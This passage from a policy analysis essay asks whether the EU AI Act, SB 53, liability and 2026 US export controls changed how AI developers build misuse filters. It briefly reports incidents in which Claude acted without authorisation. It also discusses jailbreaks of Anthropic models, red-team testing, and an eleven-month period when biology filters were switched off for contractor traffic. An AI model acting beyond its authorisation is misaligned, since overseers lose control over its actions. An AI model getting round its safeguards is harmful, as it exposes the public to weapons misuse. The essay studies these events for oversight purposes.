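Four of the five companies introduced or described weapons safeguards between April and August 2025, around the AI Act's start date. This timing is more suggestive of the law's influence, but the companies' models were also becoming dangerous at about the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each linked their new precautions to evidence about what their models could do in biology or with weapons. Competitors tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other, so their safeguards would probably have arrived close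 together without any law.

xAI's dates fit the legal explanation best. It signed the Code's safety chapter as the duties began, and about three weeks later it published its final safety framework and a document describing Grok 4's filters. However, it had already missed its own deadline for the framework, and researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Embarrassment could have produced the same documents in the same month.

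Timing is better evidence when the legal change is a surprise, because companies cannot prepare for it. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 was fairly close to a surprise. It removed the prospect of a Californian duty of reasonable care, so if that prospect had motivated Anthropic's work on filters, the work should have slowed. Instead, the company published its first classifiers about four months after the veto and was using them on a commercial model within eight months. This is slight evidence against Californian law as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the EU's rules, which were still coming.

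### Two documents from one company

Comparing two documents from the same company avoids some of these problems, since the managers, models and competitors are the same. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other rules, while its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company considers best practice. The table combines Anthropic's descriptions from July 2026 with the Midas Project's criticism of the framework.

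| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
| Hacking | Assesses cyber offence | No threshold |
| Manipulation | Assesses harmful manipulation | No threshold |
| Models acting on their own | Sabotage and loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
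| AI doing research | Not a separate category of risk | Threshold for automated research in key fields |
| Safeguards | Tiers of risk, with no binding mitigations according to the Midas Project | More detailed promises, weakened in February 2026 |
| If the company breaks it | Breach of SB 53 | No breach in itself |

The EU's rules very probably influenced which risks Anthropic's framework covers, even though the company published the framework just before California's SB 53 took effect. The framework covers all four risks that the Code makes signatories assess, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention. That match is hard to explain by the company's own convictions alone, because its voluntary policy sets no threshold for two of the four risks.

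Anthropic was already paying some attention to hacking before the law. The company says it also studies cybersecurity outside the voluntary policy's thresholds, and it has run a verification programme for security professionals. Its largest known effort on cyber filters came before the launch of Fable 5, six months after it published the framework. The law could have contributed to that effort, but an obvious rival explanation is that Anthropic needed a strong cyber filter to sell a Mythos-class model at all. Fortune (2026) reports that it had kept these models from the public since April, partly because they were so good at getting past cybersecurity defences.

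The comparison also misleads if one document changes because of the other. A company might drop a subject from its voluntary policy once its legal framework covers it, and the gap between the two would then be larger than what the law added. This may have happened with nuclear and radiological weapons. In May 2025, the threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026, Anthropic listed only chemical and biological weapons, a change that apparently dates from the February 2026 revision.

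The most important thing the revision removed was the promise to pause development. TBPN Digest (2026), a news digest, gives the lack of federal regulation as a reason, along with competition. If both reasons were sincere, a rule that bound every US developer might have preserved the promise, because rivals could not have gained by ignoring it. SB 53 could not do this because it holds each company only to its own legal framework.

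### Signatories, non-signatories and open models

A better test would compare companies that face different duties. If the Code strengthened safeguards, signatories should have improved theirs more than non-signatories did after July 2025. The AI Act binds both groups, so this test would measure only what signing adds and would miss any effect the Act had on both.

Even with perfect data, the estimated effect of signing the Code could depend on whether researchers compare absolute or proportional gains. Suppose experts needed 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak in a typical signatory's model before the Code and 40 hours a year later, while the time for a typical non-signatory's model rose from 1 hour to 8. Signatories gained 35 hours and non-signatories gained 7, so the difference in absolute gains suggests that signing added 28 hours. But the time rose eightfold in both groups, so comparing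 growth rates suggests that signing had no effect. Researchers would have to decide which measure made sense before looking at the results.

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts take to break some models, but no one has published comparable hours for every major developer before and after the Code. There are also very few non-signatories to compare. Meta is the only large American developer that refused the whole Code, so researchers cannot separate the effect of refusing from everything else about Meta.

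The obvious difference with Llama 4 was that anyone could download the model's parameters and run it without Meta's optional filters, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI could run compulsory filters on their own servers. Mistral AI signed the full Code but publishes the parameters of many of its models, so users can run those models without its filters too. In April 2026 Meta, which had still not signed the Code, released a closed model, Muse Spark, and described refusal training and system-level guardrails against weapons requests. Whether a company can put a filter between the user and the model seems to predict its safeguards better than whether it signed the Code.

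Companies also chose whether to sign. Signing was easiest for those that already had filters, so strong safeguards may have led companies to sign as much as signing led them to build safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both had weapons safeguards in place before the final Code existed. Crediting the Code for the difference between their safeguards and Meta's in 2026 would therefore get the order of events wrong.

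### What companies say about their reasons

Companies sometimes explain why they invest in safeguards. One place to look for such explanations is a share prospectus, because securities law punishes false statements. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission in its October 2026 filing that its safeguards are "incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also tells investors that its best models can already give meaningful help to people who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

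According to Ortutay, Anthropic says in general terms that its business would be harmed if malicious users caused damage or its guardrails failed to stop them. It also says that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. Improving its own filters would not prevent a rival's incident, so this part of the regulatory risk gives Anthropic little reason to invest in them.

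Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports a warning in the filing that Anthropic's stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The company has reason to warn of this, since it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that the government then designated it a national security risk. The regulatory risk in the prospectus therefore includes punishment for being too cautious as well as for being careless.

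The filing is more specific about lawsuit losses unrelated to weapons, such as the company's copyright settlement. The passages the press has quoted do not mention the AI Act or SB 53 as a reason for building any particular filter.

The length of Anthropic's risk section proves little. It fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or about 28%, compared with at most 15% in the SpaceX filing that Ortutay cites. But Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate. Shareholders can sue over a danger that a company left out, so its lawyers have a strong reason to include more. Anthropic also markets itself to business customers as the responsible developer, and a long section on danger supports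 that image.

A warning about lawsuits in a company's prospectus is only weak evidence that fear of lawsuits drives its spending on safeguards, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that, before reading the prospectus, you think there is a 50% chance that this fear drives the spending. Suppose also that the prospectus has a 95% chance of mentioning lawsuits if it does, and a 90% chance if it doesn't, because lawyers add the warning anyway. Finding the warning then raises your estimate only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

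Statements made for other purposes are slightly better evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei attributed Anthropic's biology filters to the danger of its models and said the filters reduced its margins. He noted that nothing required companies to keep such filters, and feared that some would remove them to save money. Anthropic had by then signed the Code, which requires robust safeguards, so Amodei, its chief executive, apparently did not think the Code guaranteed a filter. But he was arguing for new laws, which gave him a reason to play down the existing ones.

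Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, gave Fortune a more commercial explanation. She said the company felt able to release Fable 5 because it was more confident in its guardrails. If a filter lets a company sell a model it would otherwise withhold, the revenue may justify the filter even without the threat of a fine. Users can also apply pressure. Within days of the launch, a backlash over a guardrail that Anthropic had described deep in a 319-page safety document led the company to promise to be more open about it.

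OpenAI also explains its caution by what its models can do. It slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's safety framework, which SB 53 has required the company to follow since January. The Midas Project had accused it in February of breaking the framework. OpenAI's lawyers may well have influenced the decision, even though the company did not mention the law in its public explanation.

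### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson quotes Amodei's warning that he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Only the pause on releases is directly about misuse by customers.

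Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company's general aim was to make sure safety and security keep up with the pace of development. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He presented the measures as voluntary steps towards principles he wants Congress to adopt, so on this account the law played no part.

The Code complicates that account because it bars signatories from releasing a model if they judge the risk unacceptable. Once Anthropic had decided that its filters were inadequate, it may have had no lawful way to launch in Europe. But Anthropic judged its filters by its own criteria and could have made those criteria less strict.

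Other motives explain the pause at least as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. The pause also helped Amodei's campaign for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles in the proposal, including mandatory risk assessments, outside auditing and slower development. A company that has already slowed down can more credibly ask Congress to make its competitors do the same.

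The pause may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company could keep selling its existing models and using unreleased ones itself. In August it had reported heavy internal use of a stronger system, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Its shares rose on the news of the pause, so investors were evidently not alarmed, though one day's price change is weak evidence of their reasons.

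Still, Anthropic's pause went further than it had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but a month later it did, at least in part. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 had changed in the meantime. Criticism had grown, and the Democrats, who had promised to regulate AI, had won the House. Anthropic may therefore have paused to protect its reputation, to prepare for future law or because it was worried about the filters, and no public evidence shows which of these reasons mattered.

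A reorganisation earlier in the autumn is a better measure of investment, because it moved people. Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and assigned some of the researchers who train its models to safeguards and security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The company announced the changes in the same post that described incidents in which Claude had acted without authorisation, and within about a week of the Commission's first formal requests for information. The incidents are the more likely cause, since they gave the company a specific problem to fix, and much of the extra work was probably on containment.

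### The export controls of June 2026

The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best example of a sudden legal shock, because Anthropic could not have prepared for it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order came in a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which required only Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models.

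A jailbreak report triggered the order. An official told Axios that the Commerce Department issued it after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and Anthropic had refused to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In its account of the Amazon research, Anthropic names Fable 5 instead of Mythos and describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. That view has some outside support from a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research and said it was not geared towards attack (Fortune (2026)).

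It is much less clear whether weak safeguards were the underlying cause. Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved its launch only days before, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Testers from the US and UK governments and private companies had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking its filters without finding a universal jailbreak. If a narrow jailbreak justified an order, every leading model would have qualified for one. Anthropic officials made a similar point to the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

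Officials gave other reasons too. One said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could not have achieved by improving its filters. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the administration seems to have worried about powerful models in general. Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon may have made officials less patient with it. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security notes, so outsiders cannot properly weigh these explanations.

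The government's terms for lifting the order also suggest that its concerns went beyond the filter. Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, quotes the Commerce Secretary's statement that Anthropic had taken steps "to address the risks". According to Cyber Security News (2026), the letter relied on promises to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how the company releases models, and disclose malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises. Anthropic says government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the change, which makes it hard to argue that the old filter was the main problem.

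Even so, the order clearly changed what Anthropic did. Within 18 days the company had trained a filter against the reported technique. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and opened a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks. Some of this might have happened anyway, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. But it almost certainly would not have trained the filter, at least not so quickly, because it considered the behaviour the filter blocks to be routine defensive work.

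The threat worked because it stopped sales immediately and Anthropic knew what would help end it. Of the three legal pressures, only the AI Act could stop sales in a similar way, and the Commission had not used that power by early December 2026. A negligence suit would take years to reach a verdict.

### How strong the evidence is for each pressure

The table shows how strong the public evidence is that each legal pressure changed what developers did. A grade of "None" means that nobody has published good evidence of an effect, but there may still have been one.

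| Pressure | Safety documents | Testing and release decisions | Strength of filters in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| California's SB 53 | Strong | Weak | None |
| Fear of lawsuits after an attack | Weak | None | None |

The evidence that the law led to new documents is strong because Anthropic wrote a framework for legal purposes and included a risk that is in the Code but not in the company's voluntary policy. The best evidence that the EU affected testing and filters is the series of launches in summer 2025, especially xAI's filters and documents, but rising capabilities and public criticism explain those launches about as well as the law does.

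SB 53 may have influenced OpenAI's decision to slow Astra, since the company had to follow its own framework. That is weak evidence about a release decision, and it is not evidence that any filter became harder to break. The May 2025 filters came before SB 53 contained any duty to publish a framework, and the veto of SB 1047 did not visibly slow them.

Fear of lawsuits is the hardest of the three to judge. The prospectus shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought about failed safeguards, but they would have listed the danger anyway. Companies also have good reason to keep legal advice private, so liability could matter more than the public evidence suggests.

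The evidence of an effect is much stronger for the export order than for any of these, but it covers only one cyber filter and closer cooperation with government testers. It doesn't show that the AI Act, SB 53 or negligence law worked. Budgets or internal messages that gave a legal duty as the reason for building a filter would be stronger evidence than anything public. The Commission's investigators and lawyers for victims who sue are the most likely to obtain them.

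## Whether compliance rewards documents or resistance to attack

The law has had a clearer effect on developers' safety documents than on their filters. One likely reason is that documents take much less work to check. An official can read a safety framework in a day or two, but finding out how long a filter withstands an expert attacker can take hundreds of hours of skilled work. A company that expects officials to read the document but not test the filter has a reason to spend its money on the document.

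Suppose a regulator oversees 20 models a year and has 2,000 hours of expert time. Reviewing the paperwork takes 20 hours per model, which leaves 1,600 hours, enough for eight 200-hour attacks on filters. The regulator will certainly notice missing paperwork, but it has only a 40% chance of testing any particular filter. If the fine for either failure is $100 million, a company expects to lose $100 million by skipping the paperwork and $40 million by keeping a weak filter. The paperwork costs $1 million and a strong filter costs $50 million, so the company does the paperwork and keeps the weak filter.

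Another 800 hours of expert time would let the regulator test 12 of the 20 models. The expected fine for a weak filter would then be $60 million, and the strong filter would be worth building. So the regulator only has to test enough filters that the expected fine exceeds the extra cost of a strong one.

### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, studied a similar problem in American workplaces. Civil rights law banned discrimination but specified little about what employers had to do to comply. From *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) to *Working Law* (2016), she argued that employers responded with visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures widely until they became normal. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed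 the law, often without asking whether they worked, so courts were judging employers by a standard that employers had largely written themselves.

Edelman called the structures symbolic because they signal attention to the law. Some also reduce discrimination, and a problem arises when courts don't distinguish these from the rest. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and four colleagues coded 1,024 federal decisions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures without examining whether they were adequate.

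The first steps of this account fit AI well. The EU's phrase "sufficiently robust" is vague, companies have responded with frameworks that cover similar topics, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around publishing and implementing such frameworks. The last step is still a prediction, because regulators and courts have had little chance to decide whether to excuse a company's weak filter because it has a good framework.

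Website certification shows that a superficial check can favor the applicants it should screen out. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites' privacy and trust seals with independent ratings of their safety. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little to verify its applicants, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements seemed to be a slightly useful sign of trustworthiness.

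Disclosure laws can reduce harm. Most US states passed laws that make companies tell people when their personal data has been stolen. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that these laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, but it came from disclosure alone. These laws covered actual failures, while an SB 53 framework mostly describes what a company intends to do. A law that made developers disclose serious jailbreaks would be closer to the breach laws.

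### When a test result becomes evidence

Companies may also write down too little, because their own test reports can be used against them in court. This is mainly a future worry in AI, but it has been a problem in cybersecurity for years.

In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report that Mandiant, a security firm, had written about the bank's data breach. The bank argued that the report was confidential because lawyers had commissioned it for the lawsuit. The judge found that the bank would have wanted a similar report even without the lawsuit.

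Lawyers can guard against such rulings by having less put in writing. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about what happens after a cyberattack. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, limit the investigators' direct contact with the client, and restrict who inside the company sees the findings. Cyber insurers often arrange for the lawyers and pay for the investigation, but may not get the information they need to learn which precautions work.

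This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies record. But it doesn't measure how many later attacks succeeded as a result, and it concerns investigations after an attack rather than tests before a product launch. A developer can't easily keep red-team results from its engineers, who need the details to fix the filter, so its lawyers are more likely to discourage optional tests and frank warnings in emails.

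Insurers could reward resistance to attack. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers ask for red-teaming and use test scores to set prices. It also suggests that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would make it expensive to keep no records. Insurers do not yet seem to be checking closely. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of AI agents.

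Schwarcz and his co-authors suggest a compromise for cybersecurity. Investigators' work would stay confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired them, but companies would have to disclose specific technical findings. After a jailbreak, a company might similarly have to tell the regulator how the attack worked, which models it affected and when the company fixed the flaw, while its engineers' frank discussion stayed out of court. Victims would lose some of their best evidence of carelessness, so the company would also need to disclose when it first knew of the flaw.

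### Whether well-graded frameworks come with stronger filters

Several studies have graded developers' safety documents. The most detailed is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) by Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos of SaferAI, a French research group. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

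In another study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Stelling and her colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, though they stressed that this was not a finding of compliance. This seemingly more favourable result is compatible with the earlier one, because a company can mention nearly every topic in the Code and be precise about very few of them.

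Researchers at Stanford grade disclosure more broadly in their Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is one company's entry. In the 2025 edition, companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, and IBM scored 95. IBM publishes the parameters of its Granite models, so anyone can run them without a filter. These models may well be too weak to need one, but the index measures openness, so IBM's score doesn't show whether they are.

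None of these studies attacked a filter, so their scores can only be compared with other evidence. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI were early to put weapons filters on their models, which suggests some connection between scores and safeguards. But Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind even though the filters on its Llama 4 were optional, and five companies are too few to establish a pattern.

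A company can also loosen its written framework while strengthening its filters. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz nonetheless describes the biology filters on its strongest models as draconian, which a reader comparing the two documents would not expect. He writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, because he expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it.

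### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment required by its voluntary safety policy. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

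The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the log of what the filter would have flagged, so reviewers had no record to check. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat models. In a footnote that The Next Web points to, the company admits that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

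After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been for either harmless or harmful purposes.

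This is fairly reassuring about the 62 conversations, but less so about the red-teamers. If one of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had a 92% chance of missing it. Anthropic also thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes a weapons project needs sustained help. That is plausible, although a patient contractor could have spread questions over many short conversations.

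#### What the documents missed

Throughout those eleven months, Anthropic's published documents described its biology filters in detail. Bounty hunters and government testers attacked the filters where they were running, so their attacks could not have revealed that the filters were switched off elsewhere. SaferAI gave Anthropic its highest score during the same period. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as very low. It now says it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" at that time, and has raised the February rating to low.

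Compliance documents can be wrong even when a developer appears to have acted in good faith. Anthropic had built the filters and spent heavily on testing them, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it knew about the gap in February. But the documents were still wrong about who was using the models without protection.

#### What the documents brought to light

The public might never have learned about the gap without the August report. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic used this one to reveal embarrassing failures that it did not have to disclose. The company also warned that finding this gap made it more likely that similar ones existed. Regulators, customers and rival developers can all act on this information.

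It is less clear that writing reports helped Anthropic find the gap. The company had missed it in the first report and fixed it in April, four months before publishing the August report. The saved conversations were probably more useful than either report, because they let Anthropic search for misuse afterwards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, explains that the company is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. If the same gap affected customers whose records last only 30 days, Anthropic could not search back eleven months.

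The law played little visible part. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the gap as an incident, because nobody is known to have been hurt. It probably would not penalize the company for February's mistaken rating, since it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company that never checks its coverage can claim good faith more easily than one that checks and stays silent about what it finds, although a court might find the failure to check unreasonable.

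Publishing the gap brought Anthropic a week of bad headlines. A rival that had the same gap but never looked for it would have had none. Anthropic was willing to accept the bad publicity when it had found no victims, which is weak evidence about what other companies would do, or what Anthropic would do if it had found a victim.

### The case for process duties

Defenders of process duties can cite the August report as an example of how such duties might work. A company that must regularly assess its safeguards creates records, which let someone discover later that an assessment was wrong. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds, but they expect a great deal to depend on details such as how specific California requires frameworks to be.

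Written claims also give a regulator or insurer something to enforce. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers alleged that the company used it to protect only its firewall and not its servers. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. The alleged fault was much like Anthropic's, a real safeguard that did not cover everything. Travelers could rely on the signed statement instead of having to argue about what a reasonable company does.

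Outsiders can check documents too, and companies sometimes change them as a result. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version to match changes the two had discussed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers METR's work on the August report, was less thorough. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Neither review covered the weapons filters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

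Critics think that this kind of checking will always depend too much on the company's permission. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The groups want the government to set those standards and require independent audits. Their objection is strongest for filters, because outsiders can read a framework without permission but usually need the company's cooperation to test a filter thoroughly. The documents would still be useful to a government tester, who would want to see the company's earlier results and its list of exemptions before deciding where to attack.

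### How to tell the two apart

A reader can ask the following questions about a law, an audit or a company's own programme:

- Could a company pass even if an expert broke its filter in ten minutes? If so, the check rewards documents.
- Does anyone confirm that the filter is running for every group that can reach the model, including contractors and staff?
- Who chooses the testers, who pays them, and who can stop them from publishing?
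- What does the company have to do after a bad result? Repairing the filter or delaying the launch costs money, while rewording the framework costs very little.
- Do the original records survive long enough for someone else to recheck the conclusion?
- Did the company change its threshold after it saw the results, and did it explain why?

SB 53 fails on the first question, and Illinois's audits will mostly have the same weakness. The EU Code should rule out a filter that can be broken in ten minutes, but only if the AI Office finds out and acts. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge measured resistance to attack, but it would not have helped with the second question.

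### Rules that would make tests count

Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What happens before release | Main weakness for misuse safeguards |
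|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve the model | A private tester may want the developer's repeat business |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards | Most measures would start after 18 months |

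The two invented companies from the discussion of SB 53 illustrate the difference. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would probably learn that Company B's filter failed after 10 hours, but they would have to judge the model dangerous without a binding standard to compare it with. Under the MONITOR Act, Company B would have to wait for approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could set a standard of 100 hours. Company A's filter, which lasted 150 hours, would meet it, but Company B's would not. No bill is known to contain such a number, but the SAFE AI Act gives officials the clearest power to set one.

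#### Outside testing

Private testers can be expert and quick, but they have a reason to please whoever hires them. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors often reported falsely that emissions met the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

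The lesson should apply to filters too, because a second team can repeat an attack much as a second auditor can repeat a pollution reading. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If developers choose and pay these auditors themselves, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old one.

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft would have had a federal centre license the verifiers and fined developers $1 million per violation, such as failing to report a hazard that a verifier found. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets (Washington Examiner). Andrew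 Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, wants a "competitive market" of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes (Capitol Releases). Competition would improve the checks if a verifier lost its licence after approving a filter that soon failed, but would weaken them if developers could pick the most lenient verifier.

#### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, a developer with a weak filter immediately loses sales, which is why the export order against Fable 5 was so effective. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposed federal framework, warned that a release requirement would constrain developers only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the capacity to check compliance. An understaffed agency would have to either delay every launch or approve models on paperwork alone,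 and the second choice would again reward documents rather than resistance to attack.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder for the government to block a model than it is now. Anthropic's own filters may be among the strongest, but a weak federal rule would not make competitors improve theirs.

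#### Government evaluators

Government evaluators working inside a company could confirm that a filter was running on contractor traffic, something an outside attacker would be unlikely to discover. They would also have no financial reason to please the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. The main obstacle is recruitment, as it is for the EU's AI Office.

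Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined their bill in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The resulting SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model almost at once in an emergency, but there would be an 18-month wait for most other measures. That is longer than Anthropic took to turn its filters from expensive prototypes into a cheap system.

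#### Protection tied to measured results

A safe harbour that a developer earns by withstanding 200 hours of expert attack would work better if the regulator assigned the testers, and if the developer had to repeat the test every six months and show that its filter covered all its traffic. The safe harbour could also shield the developer from punitive damages only. The developer would still have to compensate victims, so it would have a reason to keep improving the filter after passing.

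The same law could make it legally safer for developers to look for flaws. If a developer reported a jailbreak to the regulator within two days and fixed it within 14, a court could refuse to admit the report as evidence of recklessness. A developer that took six weeks to fix the flaw would not get this protection. This would weaken the lawyers' argument against testing, but the deadlines would have to allow for new kinds of attack that expose flaws that take longer to fix.

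The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That covers a model that hacks a company on its own, but does not clearly cover a person who jailbreaks a model and uses its advice to build a weapon. Victims of misuse might therefore still have to rely on ordinary negligence law.
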